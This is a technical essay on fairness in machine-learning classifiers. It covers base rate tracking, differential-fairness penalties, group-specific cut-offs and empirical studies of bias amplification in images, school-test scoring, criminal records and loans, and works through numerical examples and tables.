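Base rate tracking is also two-sided, but Eva splits it into two requirements. The first, which closely resembles the amplification penalty, is that the gap in average scores must be no greater than the gap in base rates. The second is that it must be no smaller. Eva defends both, arguing that it would be unfair to predict similar rates of reoffending for men and women if women in fact reoffend much less often.

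The argument for the second half is strongest when a prediction describes a person and a high score harms them, as in Eva's example. With university places or job offers, an institution may have good reasons to share opportunities more equally than in the labels, and a one-sided target allows this.

The two kinds of target also differ in whether they are compatible with equalised odds. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that a classifier can satisfy both base rate tracking, which is the two-sided criterion, and equalised odds only if its predictions are perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. Suppose the base rates are 65% and 35%, and in both groups the classifier wrongly rejects 20% of people with positive labels and wrongly accepts 20% of those with negative labels. It selects 59% of the first group and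 41% of the second. This narrows the gap from 30 points to 18, which violates the two-sided criterion but satisfies the one-sided one, as ε falls from 0.619 to 0.364. Equal error rates can never raise ε above ε_data, because they mix positive and negative labels in the same way in every group.

Whether a classifier exceeds the data's disparity can depend on how one measures the gap. Stewart and colleagues give an example with two groups of three people, in which everyone in the first group has a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second has 1/2.

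| | Base rates | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Second group | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Difference | 33 points | 33 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.67 |
| ε | 0.693 | 1.099 |

The difference between the groups is unchanged and the ratio has fallen, but ε has risen, because the second group's chance of a negative outcome is now three times the first group's instead of twice. The amplification penalty would therefore apply to this classifier. Eva takes no side on whether to use differences or ratios.

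### Later methods

*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) later applied targets taken from the data to error rates. It allows a gap in error rates between groups that depends on the gap in their base rates, and flags only the excess as unfair. The aim is to avoid requiring equal error rates where that would reduce overall welfare.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, study automated scoring of school science tests. They measure the gap between how often students who are still learning English get a high score and how often other students do. Amplification is the gap in the model's scores minus the gap in human raters' scores. They show that this equals the difference between the groups' false-positive shares plus the reverse difference between their false-negative shares. The 20 extra points in the worked example come from errors in the same way.

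High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so the model had few examples of good answers in their style. Wang and colleagues add training examples instead of a penalty. A language model takes a fluent speaker's high-scoring answer and rewrites its scientific content in the style of an English learner. A second model then discards rewritten answers that do not look like real students' work. The method reduced the bias against high-scoring English learners about as much as adding real answers did, while maintaining overall scoring performance.

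Adding examples in this way has an advantage over a penalty, which can close a gap by lowering the other group's scores. The extra examples instead teach the model to recognise good answers that it had undervalued. But both methods take their baseline from the labels, so neither corrects a gap that the human raters produced.

### The inequality that remains

A classifier that exactly meets the amplification target reproduces all of the disparity in its data, which in the worked example is enough to fail the 80% rule. If discrimination caused the gap in the labels, the target makes the effects of that discrimination the standard for future decisions. Foulds and colleagues' fifth criterion, that systematic differences should be corrected, was meant to prevent this.

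Defenders of the target can reply that the penalty still reduces total inequality whenever a classifier would otherwise amplify it. Cutting ε from 1.099 to 0.619, for example, lowers the largest ratio between the groups from 3 to 1.86. The penalty is also one-sided, so ε_data is a ceiling, and a developer with evidence that the gap is unfair can choose a lower threshold. Eva's stronger reply is that narrowing a gap that reflects a real difference would itself be unfair. How well that reply succeeds depends on whether the labels can be trusted.

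The disparity that the penalty allows can also grow over time. Wang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which low scores discourage students from a minority, who then supply fewer strong answers for later training. A lender could create a similar loop by training each new classifier on the previous one's decisions. In the worked example, the amplification penalty on soft counts does not prevent the decisions from having a wider gap than the data. If those decisions become the next training labels, ε_data rises from 0.619 to 1.099, and the next classifier can reproduce the wider gap without penalty.

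## What kind of classifier each penalty produces

The parity penalty and the amplification penalty differ only in their thresholds. It is hard to predict how much either one will change the yes-or-no decisions applicants receive, because training adjusts probabilities rather than decisions.

### How the penalty acts during training

Foulds and colleagues prove that, for any one outcome, the largest log ratio between groups is the logarithm of the highest group rate minus the logarithm of the lowest. The penalty's gradient, which is how the penalty would change if each parameter moved slightly, therefore depends at each training step only on the two groups and the one outcome with the largest ratio.

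Suppose a lender approves 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the applicants in four groups. Approval rates differ by a factor of up to 4 and refusal rates by a factor of up to 1.5, so ε is ln 4, or 1.386. Raising the lowest approval rate to 11% would reduce ε by 0.095, and lowering the highest to 39% would reduce it by 0.025. Changing the rate of either middle group would not affect ε unless that group became the highest or the lowest.

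A one-point change in the smaller of the two rates affects ε more than the same change in the larger, which can encourage levelling down. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 80% of another, the largest ratio is between the refusal rates, 20% and 10%. Refusing 11% of the favoured group instead of 10% reduces ε by 0.095, while refusing 19% of the other group instead of 20% reduces it by only 0.051. For groups of equal size, the penalty pushes almost twice as hard towards refusing more people in the favoured group as towards accepting more people in the other. When most applicants are refused, as in the four-group example, the stronger push is towards accepting more of the disadvantaged group.

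The penalty can also outweigh the ordinary loss more easily for members of small groups. Everyone counts equally in the loss, but a given change in one person's probability moves the average of a group of 20 fifty times as much as the average of a group of 1,000.

Foulds and colleagues switch the penalty off for the first 50 of 500 training steps, which they found improves convergence. In *Differential Fairness*, a model trained on all the data at once learned little in those 50 steps, so its accuracy was fairly low and its predictions were similar for every group. Accuracy then rose while the penalty kept ε low. A model trained on small batches was accurate but had a high ε after five passes through the data without the penalty, and the penalty then lowered both its accuracy and its ε. The two methods ended at similar levels of accuracy and ε.

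### How far a given weight moves the classifier

A penalty with a finite λ does not guarantee that the classifier meets the target. Suppose that in the worked example a model can choose a separate probability for each combination of group and feature. Without a penalty it learns 80% for the high feature and 20% for the low one, in both groups. With the parity penalty and a λ of 0.1, the objective is lowest at these probabilities:

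| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High feature | 71.7% | 85.2% |
| Low feature | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| Average for the group | 57.5% | 42.5% |

The soft ε has fallen from 0.619 to 0.30. It stops there because a further reduction would add more to the cross-entropy than it would remove from the penalty. In this example λ must be about 0.19 before the soft ε reaches 0. The λ needed depends on the data, and a developer cannot know it in advance. Even a classifier that meets the target on its training data may miss it on new applicants, whose rates will differ slightly.

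The amplification penalty has no effect in this example for any λ, because the calibrated probabilities already meet its target. More generally, if the ordinary classifier ends up with an ε below ε_data, the penalty doesn't change the best solution. It can only have an effect during training, if ε rises above ε_data.

The two penalties are identical when the data are balanced, because ε_data is then 0. Even then, the classifier's decisions can be unbalanced. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 60 have a 70% chance of a positive label and 40 have a 20% chance. In another group of 100, 40 have an 80% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. Both base rates are 50%, but a 50% cut-off accepts 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Neither penalty would reflect this gap if computed on soft counts.

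### Why a cut-off widens the gap

A cut-off rounds each probability up to 1 or down to 0. In the worked example, this turns average probabilities of 65% for group A and 35% for group B into selection rates of 75% and 25%. Group A's rate rises because most of its members are above 50%, and group B's falls because most of its members are below.

Rounding can also remove a gap. If everyone in one group has a 65% chance and everyone in another has 55%, the cut-off accepts all of them and ε is 0. If the second group's chance is 45% instead, the cut-off accepts all of the first group and none of the second. A cut-off widens the gap most when it falls between the two groups' typical probabilities. Separately, ordinary training can also amplify disparities through what the model learns.

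Because of this rounding, even a parity penalty that works perfectly on soft counts can leave the decisions unchanged. In the worked example, the model reaches soft parity when λ is 0.19 or more, with an average probability of 50% in each group. Group A applicants then have a probability of 62.6% with the high feature and 12.1% with the low one, while group B applicants have 87.9% and 37.4%. Everyone with the high feature is still above 50% and everyone with the low feature is still below it, so the classifier accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B, as it did without the penalty.

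If the model can't use the group, it has only two probabilities to adjust, one for each value of the feature. The parity penalty brings them closer together as λ rises, but the decisions stay at 75% and 25% until λ reaches 0.6. At that point both probabilities are 50% and the model no longer distinguishes between applicants.

### The best decisions under each target

We can learn little from the soft penalty about what a developer could achieve by limiting the disparity in decisions directly. To work that out by hand for this example, we can start with the most accurate classifier, which accepts everyone with the high feature, and count how many of its decisions have to change to meet each target.

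If the classifier can treat the groups differently, rejecting one more person from group A or accepting one more from group B narrows the gap in selection rates by one percentage point. Each changed decision replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 20% chance, which means 0.6 fewer correct decisions on average. Across 200 applicants, accuracy therefore falls by 0.3 percentage points for every point by which the gap narrows.

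It remains to find the widest gap that each target allows. Write a and b for the selection rates of groups A and B, and r for e^ε1, the largest ratio that the target permits. The classifier must satisfy two limits:

a / b ≤ r  and  (1 − b) / (1 − a) ≤ r

The limit on acceptances allows a wider gap when both rates are high, and the limit on rejections allows a wider gap when both are low. The gap is widest where both limits hold exactly, which gives

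a = r / (r + 1)  and  b = 1 / (r + 1)

At ε_data, r is 65/35, so the classifier accepts 65% of group A and 35% of group B. It reaches these rates by rejecting 10 applicants with the high feature in group A and accepting 10 with the low feature in group B. These 20 changes lower accuracy by 6 points. For the 80% target, r is 1.25 and the rates are 55.6% and 44.4%. This takes 38.9 changes on average and lowers accuracy by 11.7 points. Parity takes 50 changes and lowers accuracy by 15 points.

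Now suppose the classifier can't use the group but can accept applicants at random, with a fixed probability for each value of the feature. If it rejects four applicants with the high feature at random, on average three come from group A and one from group B. The gap narrows by two points instead of four, so each point of narrowing lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, twice as much as before.

| Target | Selection rates, A and B | Accuracy using the group | Accuracy without the group |
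|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 1.099) | 75% and 25% | 80% | 80% |
| ε_data = 0.619 | 65% and 35% | 74% | 68% |
| 80% rule, 0.2231 | 55.6% and 44.4% | 68.3% | 56.7% |
| Parity, 0 | equal | 65% | 50% |

If the classifier cannot see the group, parity makes the feature useless, because any rule that favours people with the high feature also favours group A. The classifier can then do no better than a coin toss.

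The lottery that meets the amplification target accepts 80% of applicants with the high feature and 20% of those with the low one, which are the calibrated probabilities. A developer could therefore remove the amplification in this example without a training penalty, by accepting each applicant with the probability the model predicts instead of applying a cut-off. Accuracy would fall to 68%, and two applicants with identical records might get different answers.

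A developer who rules out using group membership and making random decisions has few options left. With a single high-or-low feature, the classifier can either follow the feature, which gives an ε of 1.099, or treat everyone alike, which gives an ε of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. All three targets would then lead to the same 50% accuracy. With many features, or one that varies continuously, the developer has more rules to choose from and accuracy drops less abruptly.

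### Error rates under the amplification target

A classifier that adds no disparity can still have very different error rates in different groups. One example is the lottery that accepts 80% of people with the high feature and 20% of the rest. In group A, 60 people with positive labels have the high feature and 5 have the low one. The lottery accepts 48 and 1 of them on average, a true-positive rate of 49/65, or 75.4%. In group B, 20 people with positive labels have the high feature and 15 have the low one. The lottery accepts 16 and 3 of them on average, a rate of 19/35, or 54.3%. Someone who would repay a loan is therefore much more likely to get one in group A than in group B.

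| Classifier | True-positive rates, A and B | False-positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% and 57.1% | 42.9% and 7.7% |
| Amplification target, without the group | 75.4% and 54.3% | 45.7% and 24.6% |
| Amplification target, using the group | 80.0% and 62.9% | 37.1% and 20.0% |
| Parity at 50% each, using the group | 61.5% and 71.4% | 28.6% and 38.5% |

The parity classifier that uses the group reverses the difference, so qualified applicants in group B have the better chance of selection. Requiring equal error rates gives a result in between. When the classifier can use the group, the most accurate one that satisfies equalised odds selects 55.5% of group A and 44.5% of group B, and is right 68.3% of the time. This is almost the same classifier as the one for the 80% target, but only by coincidence, and the two would differ with other base rates.

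Calibrated probabilities would not solve the problem either. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows that calibration is compatible with equalising at most one kind of error, such as false negatives.

### Targets as changes in the cost of errors

The worked example fits a general theory of the most accurate classifier under a limit on disparity. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) start by asking how well someone could guess a person's group from the decision alone. In the worked example, an observer who guesses "group A" after every acceptance and "group B" after every rejection is wrong 25% of the time, averaged over the two groups. The gap in selection rates is 1 minus twice this error rate, or 50 points. The error rate is 35% at the amplification target, where the gap is 30 points, and 50% at parity, where the gap is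 0.

A limit on the gap therefore requires the classifier to be bad at a second task, predicting the group. Menon and Williamson show that a limit on the ratio of selection rates can be written in a similar way, if one kind of wrong guess about the group counts for more than the other. For two groups, a limit on ε restricts both the ratio of acceptance rates and the ratio of rejection rates.

A fairness constraint in effect changes how much each kind of mistake counts. A 50% cut-off is best when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, and an 80% cut-off is best when wrong acceptances are four times as bad. Menon and Williamson prove that, when the classifier can use group membership, the best rule under their penalty has a separate cut-off for each group, higher for the favoured group and lower for the other.

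*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* gives an explicit formula. Its 2024 analysis sets the cut-offs at

1/2 + t / (2 × group's share of the population) for the favoured group

1/2 − t / (2 × group's share of the population) for the other group

where t is a single number that depends on how much disparity the developer allows. The cut-off for a group that makes up 10% of the population moves nine times as far as the cut-off for the remaining 90%. As t rises the disparity never increases, according to *FairRR* (2024), so choosing a target amounts to choosing how far to move along one path. The amplification target is a point on that path, a parity constraint with slack equal to the data's disparity.

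In the worked example each group is half of the population, and all three targets have the same cut-offs, 80% for group A and 20% for group B (t = 0.3). Group A applicants with the high feature are exactly on their cut-off, as are group B applicants with the low feature, so accepting or rejecting them is equally good under the adjusted costs. The targets differ only in how many of these applicants the classifier accepts. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proves more generally that the best rule uses a cut-off for each group and may have to randomise at the cut-off. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, find the same when many people can share the same probability, as happens with a yes/no feature.

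When the classifier can't use the group, each person's cut-off depends on how strongly their features suggest which group they belong to. In the example, 75% of applicants with the high feature are from group A, so the rule sets a higher cut-off for all of them, including the 25 from group B. Under the lottery at ε_data, 5 of those 25 lose their places on average, although the change was meant to help their group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this adjustment of individual cut-offs to several protected characteristics.

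Zeng and colleagues also prove that accuracy falls faster as a limit on disparity gets tighter, or at best at a constant rate, as in the worked example. Removing the last few points of disparity before parity therefore reduces accuracy the most per point, and a target set at the data's disparity avoids that loss. Menon and Williamson add that a limit does not reduce accuracy if the ordinary classifier already meets it, which is the formal version of the case where the amplification penalty has no effect.

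For gaps and ratios in selection rates, the limit and the penalty are equivalent, in that for every limit there is a λ at which the penalised problem has the same best solution, though other solutions may be equally good at that λ. In the worked example, when the classifier can use group membership, the error rate rises by 0.3 points for each point by which the gap narrows. A penalty of λ times the gap therefore changes nothing if λ is below 0.3 and closes the gap completely if λ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, every gap from 50 points to 0 is equally good. If the penalty applies only to the part of the gap above 30 points, any λ above 0.3 brings the gap to exactly 30 points. The selection rates can still vary, since 75% and 45% give the same gap and the same accuracy as 65% and 35%.

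### What training with a smooth penalty recovers

These results describe the best possible decisions, but training uses a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the count of errors or the gap in decisions. Menon and Williamson warn that decisions can be unfair even when the surrogate fairness term has a good value, as happens with soft parity in the worked example.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work out when training on surrogates still leads to the best decisions for the penalised problem. Their conditions concern how steeply the surrogates rise or fall at a score of 0, which corresponds to the cut-off. The score is the number a model produces before converting it to a probability. For demographic parity, one condition is that the difference in slope between positive and negative labels in the ordinary loss equals the difference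 in slope between the two groups in the fairness term. Otherwise, training trades accuracy for fairness at the wrong rate near the cut-off, where decisions change.

A common method satisfies these conditions. It uses cross-entropy and a fairness term that is linear in the score, so that a higher score adds to the objective for members of one group and subtracts from it for members of the other. Song and colleagues show that, with enough data and a flexible model, the trained probability is

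calibrated probability − λ × (chance that the person is in group A − group A's share of the population)

Applying a 50% cut-off to this adjusted probability gives the same decisions as the best rule of Menon and Williamson.

The guarantee holds only while the adjusted probability stays between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain λ, the objective has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by making some scores more extreme. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the classifier stayed close to the best one until λ passed this limit, which was 1.18, and then became much worse.

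In the worked example, if the model can use the group, their formula gives applicants in group A with the low feature an adjusted probability of 0.2 − 0.5λ. Once λ passes 0.4, this falls below 0 and the objective no longer has a minimum. But no decision changes until λ reaches 0.6, when the adjusted probability for applicants in group A with the high feature falls to 50%. The limit therefore rules out every penalty strong enough to change a decision here.

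If the model can't use group membership, the limit is 3.2 and training is well behaved over a wider range of λ. The classifier still selects 75% of group A and 25% of group B until λ reaches 1.2. Above that, it accepts only applicants with the low feature, so it selects 25% of group A and 75% of group B. This happens because the fairness term has no lower bound and continues to reward a lower rate for group A after the gap has closed. The penalty of Foulds and colleagues avoids this because ε rises again if the disparity reverses.

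Song and colleagues found a similar reversal in real credit records. They trained classifiers to predict serious late payment among 150,000 borrowers, with a penalty on the gap in true-positive rates between people under 25 and everyone else, which is one half of equalised odds. With a support vector machine, the gap fell from 0.127 without a penalty to 0.0015 at a λ of 0.9, with no increase in the cost of errors. At a λ of 2 it was 0.489, almost four times the original gap. With logistic regression the best λ was about 0.4, so a weight that suits one model can be too strong for another.

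The theory does not cover the ε penalty, because it applies only to fairness terms that add up contributions from individuals. ε is a log ratio between group averages, so one person's effect on it depends on everyone else in the group. The worked example also shows that the soft version of ε can fall to 0 through changes that do not affect decisions. Raising the probability for group B's high-feature applicants from 80% to 87.9% increases the group's average, but the classifier was already accepting all of them.

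One remedy is a soft count that follows the decisions more closely. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) finds that earlier surrogates track the true gap poorly on a small artificial dataset. It instead counts each person as tanh(c · max(0, score)), which is 0 for everyone below the cut-off and approaches 1 above it. With c = 3, an applicant at 80% counts as 0.9995 of an acceptance and one at 20% counts as 0. The soft rates in the worked example would then be almost exactly 75% and 25%, and the amplification penalty would apply. A larger c makes the count more accurate but gives the optimiser a less useful gradient. People below the cut-off contribute no gradient, so the penalty acts only on people the classifier already accepts.

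Another remedy is to train the classifier in the ordinary way and set the cut-offs afterwards. Menon and Williamson suggest estimating each applicant's probability of a positive label and then applying the adjusted rule. Changing the target disparity requires no retraining. Zeng and colleagues do the same, and find the cut-offs by searching over a single number until the decisions have the disparity the developer chose. Either method can aim for a disparity of ε_data in the decisions themselves. But the developer must use each applicant's group when deciding, or train a second model to estimate it from the other features.

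## When ordinary training amplifies disparities

The amplification penalty has no effect unless ordinary training would leave a classifier with a wider gap than the one in its data. Some of the widening comes from the cut-off that turns probabilities into decisions. The rest comes from what the model learns, which depends on the data, the size of the model and the length of training. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly with images, where they can control the data, and more recently with school tests, criminal records and loans.

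### Repairing the measure

The 2017 score of Zhao and colleagues tracks the gender that each activity or object appears with more often. Wang and Russakovsky showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) that this score can be wrong even about whether a gap has grown or shrunk.

Suppose 30 of the 90 people in one group have a positive label, and 20 of the 30 people in another. The label is twice as common in the second group, but it is scored as typical of the first because most of the people who have it belong to that group. A model that gives the label to everyone in the second group and nobody in the first widens the gap as far as possible, but its score is −0.6, which suggests a large reduction.

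The same thing happened with real photographs. Men appear in 56% of the oven images in COCO, a standard image collection, so the score links ovens with men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so an image of a woman is more likely to include an oven than an image of a man is.

The score also mixes two different errors, because the model predicts both the object and the person's gender. Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that this happened because the model predicted "man" too often in images of keyboards. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men (0.20% of them, against a true figure of 0.32%).

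Their replacement, directional bias amplification, measures the two effects separately. For the effect of group on predicted task, the formula is

amplification = average over groups g and tasks t of ± [ P(model predicts t | group g) − P(t in the labels | group g) ]

The sign is plus if the task is more common in that group than in the data as a whole, and minus if it is less common. For the effect of task on predicted group, the formula compares P(model predicts g | t) with P(g | t) instead.

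In the worked example, group A has an above-average rate of positive labels, and its rate rises from 65% in the labels to 75% in the predictions. Group B has a below-average rate, which falls from 35% to 25%. Both changes count as +10 points, so the amplification, which is their average, is 0.10. With two groups, this is always half the change in the gap, provided the group that is better off in the labels is also better off in the predictions. A lender that has applicants' groups on record needs to measure only the effect of group on decision. Amplification in ε also measures this effect, but with ratios instead of differences.

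Wang and Russakovsky also found that much of the amplification reported in 2017 came from the gender predictor's cut-off. The predictor labelled 75.6% of the object images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off until the two figures matched reduced the 2017 score from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021.

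Amplification also varies more than accuracy when developers repeat the same training from different random starting points. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each on photographs of faces. The networks' ranking by accuracy stayed the same from run to run, but the ranges for amplification overlapped so much that no network was reliably fairer than another. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness measure without any margin of error.

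### Planting a known bias

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a test in which they knew exactly how much bias the data contained. They took standard collections of small images, such as Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-100 (animals, vehicles and other objects), and randomly chose half of the object types to count as positive. They then inverted some of the images and treated inverted and ordinary images as two groups. Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, so any link between group and label was one they had planted.

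At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. About 80% of the ordinary images then had positive labels, compared with 20% of the inverted ones, a gap of 60 points. A model that ignored the objects and used only inversion would be right 80% of the time. But it would label every ordinary image positive and every inverted image negative, widening the gap to 100 points.

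Hall and colleagues used the directional measure and averaged their results over 20 random choices of the positive types. They found amplification at every intermediate level of planted bias, but none when they planted no bias. On Fashion MNIST there was also none when group completely determined the label, because the gap was already as large as possible. On CIFAR-100 the model narrowed the gap in that case, probably because it sometimes failed to recognise an inverted image.

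Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 model, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. They tried depths from 8 to 110 layers, widths from 4 to 64 channels, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.00001 to 0.01. In all three cases, amplification was lowest at a middle value. They suggest that a small model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here inversion, while a large model can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident about the object.

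Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Deeper and wider models were always more accurate in the range tested, even where the added depth or width increased amplification. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore choose one that amplifies disparities more than necessary.

Amplification varied less regularly with the size of the training set, which ranged from 10% to 100% of the images. It was low with very little data, probably because the models had not learned the planted pattern well enough to exaggerate it. Beyond a certain size, it fell as the training set grew.

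Hall and colleagues also measured overconfidence. A model is overconfident when, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Among larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Shrinking the training set steadily increased overconfidence, while amplification rose and then fell. Measuring overconfidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring amplification.

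Amplification was strongest early in training, when the model was quickly becoming accurate on images whose label matched their group's usual one but was still mostly wrong about the others. It declined as the model learned to recognise objects, then rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the groups depended on the object, the model instead narrowed the gap early in training.

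A last experiment varied the difficulty directly by blending two CIFAR-10 photographs, one showing the group and the other the class. Models narrowed the gap while the class photograph was more visible, but increasingly widened it once the group photograph was more visible. If the same holds for lending, amplification is most likely where an applicant's group is easy to infer, for example from an address, and repayment is hard to predict. But Hall and colleagues tested only images with two artificial groups and a yes/no label.

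### Why training learns the majority first

A later paper, *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025), explains part of this pattern mathematically. It splits the training loss into one part from the majority and another from a small minority. Each training step follows the combined slope of the two parts, and the majority's slope is usually so much steeper that the model learns almost as if the minority were absent.

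The simplest example has a single parameter. The majority's loss is lowest at 0 and the minority's at some value c, but the minority's loss has only 1% of the weight, so the total loss is lowest at about 0.01c. If training starts at −2c and takes small steps, it needs about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 228 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to 0.01c. A developer watching the total loss would see almost no improvement during those extra steps and might stop too early.

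Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay as the extra training a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on the minority, as a percentage of the training it needed to reach 90% overall. In Adult, a set of American census records often used in fairness research, the model predicts whether a person has a high income. The minority was women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the training data, and the delay was 416%. A model that reached 90% overall after 10 passes through the data would need about 42 more to reach 90% for these women. If training stopped after those 10 passes, the model would predict high incomes for too few women, which would widen the gap between men and women unless it also did so for men.

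The delay was shorter in larger networks. On images with 50 examples of one class and 5,000 of each of the nine others, it was 450% for a network with 543,000 parameters and 145% for one with 42 million. Bachoc and colleagues saw the same kind of delay with XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees and is often used for tabular data such as loan records.

Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger models and longer training, whereas Hall and colleagues found more amplification in their largest models. The two findings are compatible, because Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the training data. A large model can fit every minority example in its training data and still perform badly on new members of the group.

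### When one model serves two groups

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) predicted how disparities would change with model size and regularisation, which is any restraint on how closely a model fits its data, such as weight decay. They used a simplified model, a linear regression on random mixtures of the original features, because its expected error has an exact formula when the dataset is very large. The number of mixtures determines the model's size.

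Their definition of amplification uses errors on new data, not base rates. They train a single model on both groups and a separate model on each group, then calculate the gap between the groups' errors under each arrangement. Amplification means that the single model's gap divided by the separate models' gap is above 1. The most accurate classifier in the worked example is right for 80% of each group, so a similar comparison of error rates would show no disparity, even though the classifier raises ε from 0.619 to 1.099.

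The theory predicts amplification even when the two groups are the same size, provided that the features relate to the outcome differently in each. For equally large groups of this kind, the main results were:

| Model | Gap of the single model compared with separate models |
|---|---|
| Strong regularisation, or training stopped early | About the same |
| Fewer parameters than examples, weak regularisation | Smaller |
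| More parameters than examples, weak regularisation | Larger |

If the data also have more features than examples, amplification is greatest when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. At that size the single model has just enough parameters to fit every example, random errors included, and its predictions for new people become erratic. Separate models have half as many examples each, so they reach this point at half the size. Their own gap is unusually large there, so the single model looks better by comparison.

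For unequal groups, Subramonian and colleagues studied a minority whose data contain irrelevant features that do not vary in the majority. The single model's errors for the minority could rise sharply at several model sizes, and at more sizes when more of the features were irrelevant. In some cases the minority's errors remained higher no matter how large the model was.

Label noise can increase or reduce amplification. When the number of features was close to the number of examples, noisier labels in one group widened the single model's gap in large models. But noise also widens the gap between separate models, because the model for the noisy group is trained only on that group's labels.

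Simulated data agreed closely with the formulas, although the largest gaps varied a lot between runs. Subramonian and colleagues then tried a more realistic case with a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, and trained the network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. As the theory predicted, a single network had a smaller gap than separate networks for each colour, because what it learned from the more accurately labelled red digits also applied to the green ones.

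Combining two groups in one model is therefore most likely to help the group with worse data when the same features predict the outcome in both. This test confirmed the predicted direction for one dataset. It is weaker evidence for the exact sizes at which amplification should appear, because the formulas for those sizes assume normally distributed data and a linear model.

### Adding examples for the missing group

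The BRIDGE study by Wang and colleagues tested for bias amplification when one kind of example is very rare. Their models scored California Science Test answers, which human raters mark 0, 1 or 2. On a typical question, under 4% of the answers by students still learning English received a 2.

Their split of amplification into differences in false positives and differences in false negatives shows whether a gap grew because the model gives one group too many favourable predictions or the other too few. A single figure such as ε cannot show this. In the worked example, each kind of error accounts for 10 of the 20 extra points.

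Wang and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each for reliable testing, but trained on only about 1,400 answers per question. These included roughly 5 to 25 top-scoring answers by English learners. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, ten times per question and compared four ways of adding 20 more such answers. The figures are amplification in percentage points, averaged over the ten runs.

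| Question | No addition | Real answers | Copies of existing answers | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Ordinary training amplified the gap on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. BRIDGE, which rewrites strong answers by fluent speakers in the style of English learners, reduced the average amplification by 44% and changed accuracy by no more than 0.24 points. Copies and paraphrases of the few existing answers did little to reduce the amplification or made it worse.

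The improvement was inconsistent. No method helped on question 4, and results for the same question often varied between runs by as much as the effect. Wang and colleagues report that the reductions were statistically significant on questions with a larger initial problem, such as 1 and 5, but not on question 3.

Widening a gap by one percentage point can matter more than it seems when top scores are rare. Suppose 4% of English learners and 22% of other students earn the top score of 2, and the model lowers the English learners' rate to 3%. The gap grows by one percentage point, but ε rises from 1.70 to 1.99, and English learners lose a quarter of their top scores.

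Extra examples address the model's mistakes on English learners' good answers. A penalty may leave those mistakes in place, because it could close the gap by raising the probabilities of English learners' weak answers.

The penalty has a target, so it stops having an effect when the gap matches the data. Adding 20 examples has no such target, and it slightly overshot on question 1. Wang and colleagues did not test a penalty, so their results do not show which remedy works better. A developer could also use both, adding examples to correct the errors and the penalty to limit any remaining amplification.

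### Criminal records and loans

Three analyses of COMPAS data each reached a different result. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS's own scores and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. False-positive rates still differed widely between Black and white defendants at all realistic cut-offs.

In the second analysis, *DPA*, a decision tree used each person's age, number of earlier offences and three counts of juvenile offences. In the records, 55.8% of Black defendants and 41.6% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. The tree predicted a new arrest for 51.3% of Black defendants and 44.6% of white defendants, so the gap fell from 14.3 points to 6.7, and ε from 0.295 to 0.140. An amplification penalty on these decisions would have been zero.

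Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, found the opposite with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. They report that the COMPAS records contain racial bias and that such models make it worse, with equivalent results for mortgage loans. But they identified bias with causal methods, which test whether race itself leads to a higher risk score, whereas the decision-tree figures compare the two groups' overall rates. The findings may therefore differ because of the measure as well as the model, so they do not show that logistic regression amplifies disparities where a decision tree does not.

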